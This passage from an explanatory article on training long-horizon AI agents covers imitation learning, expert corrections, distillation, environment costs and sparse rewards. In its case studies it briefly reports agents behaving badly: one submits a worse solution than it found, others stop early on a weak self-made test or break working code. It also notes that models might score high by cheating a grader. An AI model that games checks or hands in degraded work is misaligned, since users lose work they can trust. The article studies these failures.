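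If every step has its own reward, *R* grows with *T*, and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion. This matches the best guarantee previously known for DAgger. Foster and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert can do better in general.

Stochastic experts, which may act differently in the same state, are harder to copy. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so making it ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many. The number needed still does not depend on the task's length, *T*, if the total reward is bounded, but it can grow with *T*² if there is a reward at every step, even when the learner can consult the expert. The difficulty of copying stochastic experts matters for agents because they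 usually learn from a larger language model that samples its answers at random.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and on the Atari game Beamrider. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the total stayed bounded. In Walker2d, the gap between copy and expert was about the same at every horizon, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly as the horizon grew. These cases were favourable because the copy had the same architecture as the expert, so it could in principle match the expert exactly, and because walking for 500 steps takes no more skill than walking for 50.

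In another experiment by Foster and colleagues, a small language model had to close sequences of brackets in the right order, and the copy did get worse as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to the expert, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences. Building a library is probably more like the brackets than like walking, since a 200-step job needs planning that a 20-step repair doesn't.

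The assumption that the model can match the expert is also doubtful when a small language model copies a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the error again depends on length when this assumption fails. Even if some version of the small model would be a close copy, training on the next token may produce a much worse one, with an error larger by a factor proportional to *T*. This limit applies to any training objective that adds up a loss over the steps, including those that methods like DAgger use.

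An expert's help during training may still be useful for other reasons. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but a wrong first action is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that only has demonstrations must master the hard first step, whereas DAgger can skip it and learn the correction. The researchers call the example somewhat contrived, but agents often face tasks where fixing a bad first attempt is easier than getting it right immediately.

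### Unfamiliar states without mistakes

A model can also reach unfamiliar states without making any mistakes, because a task is longer than those it trained on. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of operations on tables, such as sorting or filtering rows. At each step the model saw every table produced so far and two possible next operations, and had to write the command for the right one. The environment rejected wrong commands without changing any table, and the model could issue up to twice as many commands as the task required.

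Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was trained on 200 correct workflows of 4 steps each. It then completed all 20 test tasks with 4 steps, but only 5 of 20 with 8 steps and none of 20 with 16. The model could learn the longer tasks, since a version trained on 8-step workflows completed all 20 tasks of that length, and a version trained on 16-step workflows completed 17 of 20.

To test whether the model was failing because of its own earlier errors, the researchers placed it in states reached through only correct actions and asked it for a single action. From the fifth step onwards in the 16-step tasks, it was right 50.4% of the time, about as often as someone guessing between the two options. Accumulated mistakes therefore can't fully explain the failures.

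Many of the errors came from how the harness presented the state. When the prompt showed only the contents of the tables needed for the next operation, accuracy in the same test rose to 98.3%, and the model completed 18 of the 20 tasks with 16 steps without further training. This view also showed the model which table mattered, so the researchers ran a control in which the prompt named that table. The model then completed 7 of 20 tasks with all tables visible and 19 of 20 with the others hidden, so the hint explains only part of the gain. Lengthening the prompt did little harm by itself. Adding eight irrelevant tables made the prompts for 8-step tasks more than four times as long, but the model still completed 7 of 20 tasks, compared with 8 before.

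Switching from the shortened view to the full one also caused failures. In each of three training runs, versions trained on 16-step tasks with the shortened view completed all 50 test tasks in that view but none of the 50 with every table visible. A change in what the harness displays can therefore disrupt a cloned agent as much as a mistake can.

Adding a few longer examples can help considerably. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, trained small models from scratch on a crafting game in which the player combines items to make a target item. A model trained only on tasks of 1 to 5 steps solved 93% of such tasks at least once in eight attempts, but under 1% of tasks with 6 to 8 steps. Adding 5% of the available examples with 6 to 8 steps raised that to 52%. Tasks of nine or more steps were harder. After training on 5% of the available examples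 of that length, the model solved only 11% of them, although it had already trained on all the shorter examples.

These results also show why measuring an agent's accuracy in the demonstrator's states is a poor substitute for letting it attempt the task. Nie and colleagues compared two 27-billion-parameter models in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of science experiments. The model trained on tasks of mixed length chose the reference action more often than the one trained only on short tasks (81.6% vs. 69.8%), but it completed fewer runs (27 of 90 vs. 46 of 90). The two training sets differed in more than length, so the cause is unclear.

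### Corrections from a stronger model

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured distribution shift in agents that fix software bugs. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two "student" models trained to copy it, using 50 rollouts per model on 10 problems. A separate model converted the history at each step into a list of numbers representing its content, and the researchers used these lists to calculate the distance between the students' histories and Claude's. The distance dipped until about step 10, rose sharply until step 30 and then kept growing. Random subsets of Claude's own rollouts stayed close together. The measure can't distinguish a harmful departure from a different but equally good approach, so the results are evidence that the students drifted from Claude, but don't show whether the drift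 made their work worse.

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy adapts DAgger. The student begins the task, and at a random point within the first 30 steps the expert takes over and finishes it. The expert sees the history so far but isn't told that another model produced it. In one example, the student spent 29 steps failing to find a bug before the expert took over, found it, wrote a fix and tested it. They kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part.

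Because the expert finishes the task, the tests can show whether its correction worked. In DAgger, the expert supplies a single action at each state and the student carries on, so nobody finds out whether the expert's advice would have led to success. However, DAgger's theoretical guarantee no longer holds when the expert takes over and finishes the task.

The 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Training on 3,000 complete expert trajectories raised its score to 36.0%. A mix of 961 corrections and 961 complete trajectories reached 39.0% with fewer examples, and 961 corrections with 2,000 complete trajectories reached 40.0%. In early experiments the mixture also beat corrections alone, so the complete expert trajectories still helped.

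When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the student on its own part of each run, the score fell back to 31.8%, losing nearly all the gain. Those runs had all succeeded, but they still contained the student's mistakes, and cloning copies the mistakes along with everything else. Later takeovers seemed to help slightly more than early ones, but the difference was at most 8 problems out of 500, too small to be conclusive.

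### A teacher that grades every token

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained, called the student, carries out the whole task itself, and a stronger model, called the teacher, grades each token the student writes. "On-policy" means the training data comes from the student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher supplies the reward.

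The teacher receives the same history *h* as the student and computes its own probabilities for the next token. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) gives the loss as

loss = average over *h* of KL( π(· | *h*) ‖ *q*(· | *h*) )

where π stands for the student's probabilities and *q* for the teacher's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average runs over histories that the student reached, so the training covers the states that cloning misses.

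One common version assigns an advantage of log *q* − log π to each token the student wrote, where *q* is the teacher's probability for the token and π is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is log(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is about +0.6. A bad edit at step 40 can therefore get a negative advantage even if the run later succeeds, which cannot happen under GRPO.

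Men and colleagues compared the two methods under controlled conditions. They trained three models on the crafting game: one on good plans only, one on equal numbers of good and poor plan types, and one on twice as many poor types as good. They then trained each model further on tasks of nine or more steps, using either on-policy distillation or GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. The table gives the success rate averaged over short, medium and long test tasks.

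| Plans in the original training data | Before | After distillation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good only | 79.3% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| Good and poor, 1 to 1 | 26.1% | 41.3% | 38.5% |
| Good and poor, 1 to 2 | 15.2% | 33.8% | 13.6% |

Neither method helped the first model, which already planned well. Distillation's advantage over GRPO was clearest on the third model. That model had never solved a long task in testing, so GRPO had almost no successes to learn from. When it was trained on short tasks instead, GRPO raised its average to 22.6%. Even after distillation, the model solved only 5.3% of the long tasks, and most of its improvement came on short ones.

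Distillation also made the students' attempts less varied. When the second model had eight attempts at each task and needed only one success, it solved 54.7% of tasks after GRPO and 46.4% after distillation.

The comparison favours distillation in one respect, because the teacher was close to ideal. In another experiment, the teacher had learned different recipes from the student's for the same items, such as making wool from cotton seed instead of from a lamb. Distillation damaged the student's knowledge of its own recipes and did not fully teach it the teacher's.

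Even a good teacher model can score a student model's actions badly, because it scores each token without information about how the run ends. If the student finds an unusual approach that works, the teacher will still give it a low score because it is unusual. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) reports a related effect in which small students overtook their larger teachers partway through training, then lost much of that lead as distillation continued. The proposed explanation is that early training mostly corrects the student's mistakes, while later training increasingly weakens choices that already worked. The remedy is to stop the teacher from lowering the probability of actions that were part of a successful run.

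Corrections and distillation both normally rely on a teacher better than the student, but a developer training its strongest model has no better model to use. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that the teacher could be a person, or a model that gets hints or more computing power than the student has.

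## Why recordings of long tasks are scarce, and how they are made

Behaviour cloning and most of the methods that correct its faults start from demonstrations. A demonstration of the date-library job would record about 200 steps, including the failed tests, the wrong guesses about why they failed, and the fixes. Almost nobody publishes such records, so developers have to produce them.

### What the internet leaves out

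Code-sharing sites hold many finished libraries for reading dates, along with earlier saved versions and some discussion of bugs. But programmers usually save a version once it works, and they rarely record the hour before that, in which they ran the tests, suspected the wrong file and went back. A model trained on internet text therefore gets far more examples of the results of long work than of the work itself.

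Employers can record work as it happens. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots from their work computers to train AI, according to Roytburg's *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026). Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a company spokesman as saying that the models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Neither report shows that the recordings have improved a model. A language-model agent has to write its reasoning as well as its commands, but a keystroke log leaves out the reasoning, such as why somebody opened a file.

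A recording lets a model copy one attempt. To collect more attempts, or to let the model practise, the developer also needs a working environment, with the files and programs the task requires, and a way to score the result. The date library comes with a test suite that can score the code, but for a legal memo an expert has to write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer meets.

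### What a long task costs

For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at firms that build training tasks. Several put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. One founder said $20,000 would be possible but rare.

The environment can cost much more than the task. A working replica of a website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack. One replica may be used for hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one. The interviewees found experts fairly easy to hire. They had more trouble checking that the experts did the work themselves, and that a model couldn't get a high score by cheating.

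Longer tasks cost more because experts charge by the hour. In Sequoia Capital's talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, gave the example of a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour and so costs $1,500 before any profit. Some experts charge more. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

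Foody said that developers mostly don't train agents on tasks that take over ten hours, but he expected a shift to tasks that might take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. He has an interest in that forecast because his company, Mercor, sells data for training agents on such tasks. At $150 an hour, one expert demonstration of a 1,000-hour task would cost $150,000.

AI can build environments for far less. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites an average of about $4 per environment for AutoEnv, a system that writes them automatically. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that saving money this way is usually a mistake. They assume that an attempt at a task takes 500,000 tokens, that computing costs $15 per million tokens, and that the model makes 64 attempts. One training run on the task then costs $480 in computing, and five runs cost $2,400. Paying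 only $100 for the task makes little sense if its poor quality wastes most of the $2,400.

Their company builds expensive tasks, and the estimate uses a retail price and a projected length. The argument is still reasonable, and it gets stronger as attempts get longer, but it doesn't show that machine-built tasks must be poor.

Public training data is plentiful, but most of it covers short tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared its own command-line tasks with nine other sets. The same model attempted 300 tasks sampled from each of several public sets. The nine sets averaged between 3.9 and 15.6 steps per attempt, and even in the longest set, 90% of attempts took no more than 30 steps. One of the nine, RST, averaged only 10.8 steps but was used to train a model on 327,200 trajectories. The library-building trajectories in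 *From Repositories to Training Environments* were exceptionally long, with a median of 64 steps, but there were only 10,947 of them.

### How much the model already knows

The shortage may matter less than it seems from these figures. In pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, a language model is trained on many bug reports, tutorials and forum threads in which people diagnose faults, change their plans and check their work. These texts are short, but a long task requires the same skills many times. If the model already has those skills from pretraining, a few thousand demonstrations might be enough to teach it to combine them.

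Large gains from small data sets support this view. Foody reported that reinforcement learning on 1,800 professional tasks, with about $500,000 of computing, raised the model GLM-4.7's score on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. The model also improved on benchmarks whose tasks had a different form. The 1,800 tasks were too few to have taught it law from scratch, but some of the skill may have come from earlier training that its developer did after pretraining.

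A model can also have the separate skills and still fail to use them together for hundreds of steps. The model that Nie and colleagues trained on 4-step workflows completed every test task of that length and none with 16 steps. Pretraining seems to supply most of the skills, but models probably still need examples or practice to complete long tasks. Two projects from 2026 tried to produce those examples without paying experts to write them.

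### Turning research papers into tasks

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made their demonstrations from published research. They wanted their agent to do well on PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 machine-learning papers. The agent reads a paper and has up to 12 hours to write code that reproduces its main results. A judge model then scores the code against a rubric by the paper's original authors. Liu and colleagues used a version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it.

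Liu and colleagues built a pipeline called Research-Factory to make similar tasks automatically. One agent collects papers published at three leading conferences in the past five years, and a filter selects them for quality and impact. The pipeline puts the address of each paper's official code on a banned list so that an agent attempting the task can't copy the code. A second agent then reads the paper and the official code and writes the scoring rubric. Claude 4.5 Sonnet attempted the resulting tasks, and the researchers kept thousands of its trajectories after checking their quality and scores.

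The trajectories were often too long for the context window of the model Liu and colleagues were training, which has 106 billion parameters and is based on GLM-4.5-Air. They split the trajectories into overlapping pieces, because cutting each trajectory off at the limit would have thrown away the later work, which is the scarcest part. Each piece begins with the instructions and the part in which the agent reads the paper, followed by a stretch of the later steps.

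Suppose the context has room for the date-library specification and 80 steps. With an overlap of 20 steps, a 200-step demonstration becomes three pieces: steps 1–80, 61–140 and 121–200, each starting with the specification. Step 121 appears in two of them, once with the 60 steps before it and once with no recent history. But if the agent made an edit at step 150 because of something it saw at step 10, no piece contains both steps, so the model has to learn the edit without seeing the reason for it.

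Training on these pieces raised the model's average from 115 steps and 1.5 hours per paper to 733 steps and 8.9 hours. The model had already been through general fine-tuning on knowledge, coding, mathematics and search.

Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. Because a complete attempt can take more than 12 hours, they stopped every attempt after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third. The judge scored whatever code existed at that point, so an unfinished attempt could still earn partial credit.

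During training they used a different judge from the benchmark's official one, partly to keep the model from overfitting to the official judge. They tested their judge, using rubrics written by their agent, on three other models. It ranked the models in the same order as the official judge did with human-written rubrics, but gave all three higher scores.

| Model | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| After general fine-tuning | 38.63 |
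| After copying split trajectories | 55.92 |
| After practice with a 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| After practice with a 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| After practice with a 6-hour limit (KLong) | 62.59 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the source of the trajectories | 69.75 |

Copying produced most of the improvement, but the experiment can't show how much of that came from the examples being longer and how much from their covering this particular kind of job. The gains from practice are less certain, because scores on individual papers changed a lot between stages. On one paper the score fell from 42.57 to 1.30 after the two-hour stage and was back at 35.79 after the four-hour stage. Over all three stages, practice raised the score on 14 of the 20 papers and lowered it on six.

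Outside PaperBench, Liu and colleagues compared KLong only with the version that had finished copying but had not yet practiced, so those results measure what practice added. The gains were small. KLong fixed 314 of 500 software problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 304 before practice. It solved 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks instead of 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks instead of 15. On machine-learning competitions, it gained a gold medal in one and lost a bronze in another.

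### Keeping the hard work in the task

Research papers are a ready-made source of long tasks, but developers who invent their own have to make sure the length serves a purpose. *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* (Garg, 2026) argues that longer tasks are useful for training only if the agent's decisions have consequences and somebody can verify the outcome. Making the same edit in 200 files, for example, would take many steps but teach the agent very little.

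Zou and colleagues found that whoever builds a task may accidentally do the hard part. For example, if the task is to implement a core function but the environment already contains a nearly complete version, the agent can pass by changing a single constant. The instructions still describe a demanding job and the tests still work, but a recording of the solution contains hardly any of the work a model was supposed to learn from.

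The TerminalHorizon system uses agents to build tasks and check them. First, a research agent studies documentation, code and reports of real faults, and describes a professional job and the work it should involve. A construction agent then builds the environment, a reference solution and the tests. Finally, an "independent challenger", an agent that took no part in the construction, tries the task with only the public instructions and the environment.

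The system compares the challenger's trajectory with the work the research agent planned. If the challenger skipped some of it, a reviewing step identifies the reason. The task can stay as it is if the challenger found an efficient solution, but if the files already contained the answer, the construction agent removes it, rebuilds the task and sends it back for another attempt.

Once a task passes, the system tries to extend it with requirements that serve the same goal and depend on earlier results. Before adding a requirement, it checks that the existing solution doesn't already meet it. For the date library, a good extension might require the parser to handle historical calendars, which would force the agent to reconsider its earlier design. An unrelated currency library would be a poor extension because it would be a separate task.

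TerminalHorizon produced 1,535 environments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, attempted each one twice, and Zou and colleagues kept 2,852 of the 3,070 recordings. These averaged 52.8 steps, more than three times the average of any other set they compared, though half had 40 steps or fewer.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B to copy the trajectories. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 46.8% to 60.7%. It also completed 17.2% of the office-automation tasks in AutomationBench, up from 5.5% before the training. It also improved slightly on mathematics problems, so the training did no visible harm to its general reasoning.

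Another team had trained the same base model on about 32,000 recordings from a different source. It scored 52.8% on the older Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 55.8% for the model trained on TerminalHorizon's 2,852. A smaller set of well-chosen recordings can evidently be enough. The comparison doesn't show that the recordings' length made the difference, because the two data sets also differ in their tasks and in how their creators made them.

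Zou and colleagues also tested their trained model and the original model on four research problems, with a limit of 12 hours each. On one problem, combining several views of a scene into a 3D model, the original model stopped after 12 minutes because it had scored well on a test it had designed and judged the result ready to submit. The trained model worked for the full 12 hours and found that its own test missed surfaces visible only from other views. It scored 49.0 out of 100, compared with 21.9 for the original model.

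Besides persistence, the models differed in whether they submitted their best solution. On a problem about planning a robot's route with as few button presses as possible, the original model worked for 11.4 hours and found a solution that averaged 286 presses. It then removed the part of the program that compressed the commands and submitted a version that averaged 466. The trained model found and submitted a solution that averaged about 281. Each model attempted each problem only once, so these cases show what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

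### Whether longer recordings are better

If long recordings teach a model to keep going, they might also teach it to go on for too long. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, studied this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and 59,407 trajectories by DeepSeek-V3.2. They trained four versions of the model on the same trajectories, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. Each version then attempted every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0 eight times.

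| Tokens kept per trajectory | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 10.2 hours |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 21.7 hours |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 35.4 hours |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 50.8 hours |

The version trained on the shortest recordings stopped too early. In a task to repair a program that collects data from web pages, it detected the fault but treated it as acceptable, or corrected the final report but left the faulty data in place. One likely reason is that cutting recordings at 4,000 tokens removes the ending of every longer run, so the model has only the endings of short runs to copy. The longest recordings helped most on tasks where the model had to recover from a failure. In one task, where an old program always fails to build at first, successes rose from two out of eight attempts to seven.

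The version trained on the longest recordings sometimes spoiled work that was already right. In the web-page task, it often produced a working program and then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting issue. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence. Across all tasks, its successful attempts averaged 12.7 steps, compared with 10.8 for the version trained on 12,000 tokens.

The evidence for over-persistence is weaker than the evidence for giving up. As the recordings got longer, successes on the web-page task rose from two to eight, fell to three, then rose to five with the longest recordings. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, 11 tasks improved and 13 got worse, and many of those changes were small enough to be chance.

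Dang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why longer recordings might stop helping. Let *H* be the number of the teacher's steps that training keeps from each trajectory, and *N* the number of trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ,

extra imitation loss ≤ *B*(*H*) + √2 × Γ × *M* × √((*C*(*H*) + log(2/δ)) / *N*)

*B*(*H*) is the loss from leaving out the later steps, and it reaches zero once *H* covers the whole run. *C*(*H*) measures the complexity of what the model must learn, which grows with *H* because runs become less alike as they go on. *M* is the largest possible loss, and Γ limits how much a poor fit to the opening steps can affect the whole run. A longer recording lowers the first term and raises the second.

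The formula allows for an intermediate best length but doesn't prove that there is one. It also concerns how closely the model imitates the teacher, not whether it completes tasks. Since the second term shrinks as *N* grows, the best length should increase with the amount of data. The figure of 12,000 tokens therefore applies to one small model and one data set, and it is far below the about 90,000 tokens of history that a 180-step library job produces. Zou and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens and still saw large gains.

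Dang and colleagues also tested a way to use the longer recordings selectively. They first trained the model on the opening 8,000 tokens of every recording. They then raised the limit to 16,000 tokens, ranked the later parts by the probability the model assigned them, and continued training on the most probable ones. Keeping the top 75% led to 126 successful attempts, compared with 110 for ordinary training at that length.

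Most of this gain came from training in two stages. The model had 123 successes when the second stage used all the later parts and 122 when it used a random 75% of them. Selection mattered more when the limit was 12,000 tokens and only a quarter of the later parts remained. The model then had 125 successes with the most probable quarter, 116 with a random quarter and 108 with the least probable quarter.

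Choosing the parts that the model already finds probable also has a drawback. At 16,000 tokens, training on the top 75% produced more total successes, but the model trained on the bottom 75% solved more different tasks at least once (30 vs. 26). A developer who wants reliable performance on familiar work might prefer the top 75%, while one who wants the agent to attempt new kinds of work has some reason to prefer the bottom 75%.

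### The limits of copying a stronger model

All three projects got their demonstrations from a stronger model, a practice known as distillation. This is far cheaper than hiring people. 2,852 expert demonstrations would cost about $4.3 million if each took ten hours at $150 an hour. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies trailing the leaders tend to be more interested in fine-tuning on good trajectories than in reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning is hard to set up at large scale.

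A model trained only to copy another model usually performs worse than the original. After learning to copy Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Liu and colleagues' model, KLong, still scored almost 14 points below it on PaperBench. Practice then halved the gap, and the final version of KLong beat Claude on 8 of the 20 papers.

Students can also learn their teacher's mistakes. In one run, Claude shut down the main process and so ended its own task. Checking the final score will usually catch a failure like that, but it can't catch a bad decision that the teacher later repaired.

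TerminalHorizon's filters seem to have let whole failed attempts through. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 50% of a random sample of 100 tasks, yet Zou and colleagues kept 93% of its trajectories. If the sample was typical, over a thousand of the recordings the student copied ended in failure. The student still improved, perhaps because a failed attempt can contain many good steps. It is unclear whether the student would have improved more without the failed attempts, although Lauffer and colleagues lost nearly all of their gain when they included a weaker model's flawed steps.

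How much a model gains from copying depends heavily on the data. *T1* (2026) trained a command-line agent, starting from a version of Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on synthetic trajectories raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 5.6 points, from 43.8% to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning then added another 14.6 points. Zou and colleagues gained about 15 points on the same benchmark and base model by copying TerminalHorizon's trajectories. The test conditions differed, so the comparison is rough.

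A weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger model creates, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use. Foody gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Fable. If it wrote the rubric for its own mistakes, it might get half of the criteria wrong, which would make the scores too unreliable for training. Human experts can supply some of what is missing, at the prices above.

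The other option is reinforcement learning, which can improve a model on tasks that have no good examples, as Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* points out. Barber and Denain report that developers also save the successful attempts and use them as examples in later training. This works only for tasks the model already completes at least occasionally.

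## Why one reward at the end teaches so little

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but the model has to succeed sometimes. With an outcome reward, the agent building the date library works through 200 steps and gets a single score for all of them. Researchers call such a reward "sparse", and the word covers three separate problems, so a remedy for one may not help with the others. First, the model may succeed so rarely that it has nothing to reinforce. Second, even when it succeeds, a pass or fail carries very little information. Third, the score doesn't show which of the 200 steps led to the result.

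### Finding any successes

Exploration is the problem of coming across a success in the first place. GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that a group of *N* rollouts contains both outcomes is

P(mixed) = 1 − *q*ᴺ − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

With groups of 16 rollouts, nearly every group is mixed at a success rate of 50%, and 81% are mixed at a rate of 10%. At 1%, only about 15% of groups are mixed, and the model learns nothing from the rest. At 0.1%, the share is 1.6%, so the developer has to run about 63 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, for each useful one. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also gets a signal from only about 15% of groups.

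Larger groups don't solve this. At a 1% success rate, a group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing both successes and failures, but it uses four times as many rollouts as a group of 16, and the average number of successes per rollout stays the same.

These shares are also upper limits, because they assume every task is equally hard. If the agent always solves 1% of its tasks and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 1%, but none of its groups are mixed.

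When one rollout succeeds and 15 fail, GRPO gives the success an advantage of about +3.87 and each failure about −0.26. The update then depends heavily on a single rollout, which may have succeeded partly by luck.

*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) reports an extreme case from a much simpler task, sorting words into categories. With a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the average reward stayed near zero for 100,000 episodes, and the model's outputs swung between near-certainty and near-randomness without improving. With a graded reward for answers close in meaning to the right one, the average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two rewards use different scales, so the averages don't measure how many more words the second model got right, but only the graded reward gave the model a useful signal to learn from.

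### The information in a pass or fail

Suppose the agent does succeed sometimes. How much can it learn from finding out whether it did? Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. For a pass or fail with success rate *q*, the average is

bits per rollout = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

A pass/fail reward provides the most information on average, 1 bit per rollout, when the agent succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, a success provides 6.6 bits because it is surprising, but 99 rollouts in 100 fail and provide about 0.01 bits each, so the average is 0.08 bits. At that average, a library job with 90,000 tokens of history would yield about one bit per 1.1 million tokens.

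Longer tasks make both problems worse, as the table shows for an agent with 99% step accuracy that never repairs an error.

| Steps in the task | Success rate | Groups of 16 that are mixed | Bits per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 200 | 13% | 90% | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 10% | 0.06 |
| 700 | 0.09% | 1.4% | 0.01 |

When a rollout grows from 200 to 500 steps, it yields a tenth as much information and is two and a half times as long, so the information per step falls by a factor of about 25.

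A rollout contains far more information than its score. For example, an error message may show exactly which import failed. But the GRPO update excludes tool output, so the model learns from the message only through its effect on the final result.

Ord compared these amounts with pretraining in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then receives the correct one. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable from the preceding text, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of the training. As a check, he notes that GPT-4 had roughly 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and trained on roughly 10¹³ tokens. That also comes to about 3 bits per token.

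For reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, Ord assumed that a typical attempt takes 10,000 tokens, so a pass or fail result gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents, he used the example of OpenAI's o3, which succeeded about half the time on METR tasks that take people an hour and a half. He guessed that each attempt took about a million output tokens. If so, the result gives less than one bit per million tokens, about a millionth of what pretraining offers. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who noted that if each project lasted a month, an agent would have to work for a month to learn one bit.

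Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less. A graded score can carry more than one bit. If the date library has 100 tests, the number passed could in principle carry up to 6.7 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Ord also notes that some bits are more useful than others, since knowing whether the program works is much more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

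Reinforcement learning works even though a pass or fail supplies very few bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that it often produces strong gains in as few as ten updates, which pretraining never does. The essay speculates that this is because all of those few bits concern success, whereas most of the many bits from pretraining help the model predict words that have no bearing on whether a task succeeds.

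As evidence, the essay says that models improve less when developers repeatedly fine-tune them on their own successful rollouts than when they use reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning computes a loss on every token. It gives no measurements, and the difference could have another cause. Fine-tuning on successes discards failed rollouts, while reinforcement learning also makes the behaviour in them less likely.

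*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, gives better evidence that a model can gain a lot from very little information, though the evidence comes from mathematics problems rather than agent tasks. LoRA is a method that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning with Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest possible add-on, with 3 million parameters, did as well as training all 8 billion. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt it supplied at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, learned from only 5.3 million bits.

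However, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* acknowledges that so few bits are not enough to teach a model from scratch. Reinforcement learning works when the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns from text that resembles the tasks to come. This raises the starting success rate and leaves less for the model to learn through reinforcement learning.

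To reconcile his argument with the evidence, Ord guesses that reinforcement learning's weakness is a lack of breadth. Pretraining on everything improves a model at thousands of tasks nobody had in mind, while reinforcement learning mainly improves it at the tasks it practises. The KLong experiments fit this guess, since practice helped much more on PaperBench, the benchmark it was meant for, than on the others. But the model that practised on Mercor's professional tasks also improved on benchmarks with a different form.

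In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord looked for the inefficiency in benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. He found that reinforcement learning typically needed 10,000 times as much computing power to match the gain from using 100 times as much to run the model. He concluded that such increases would soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

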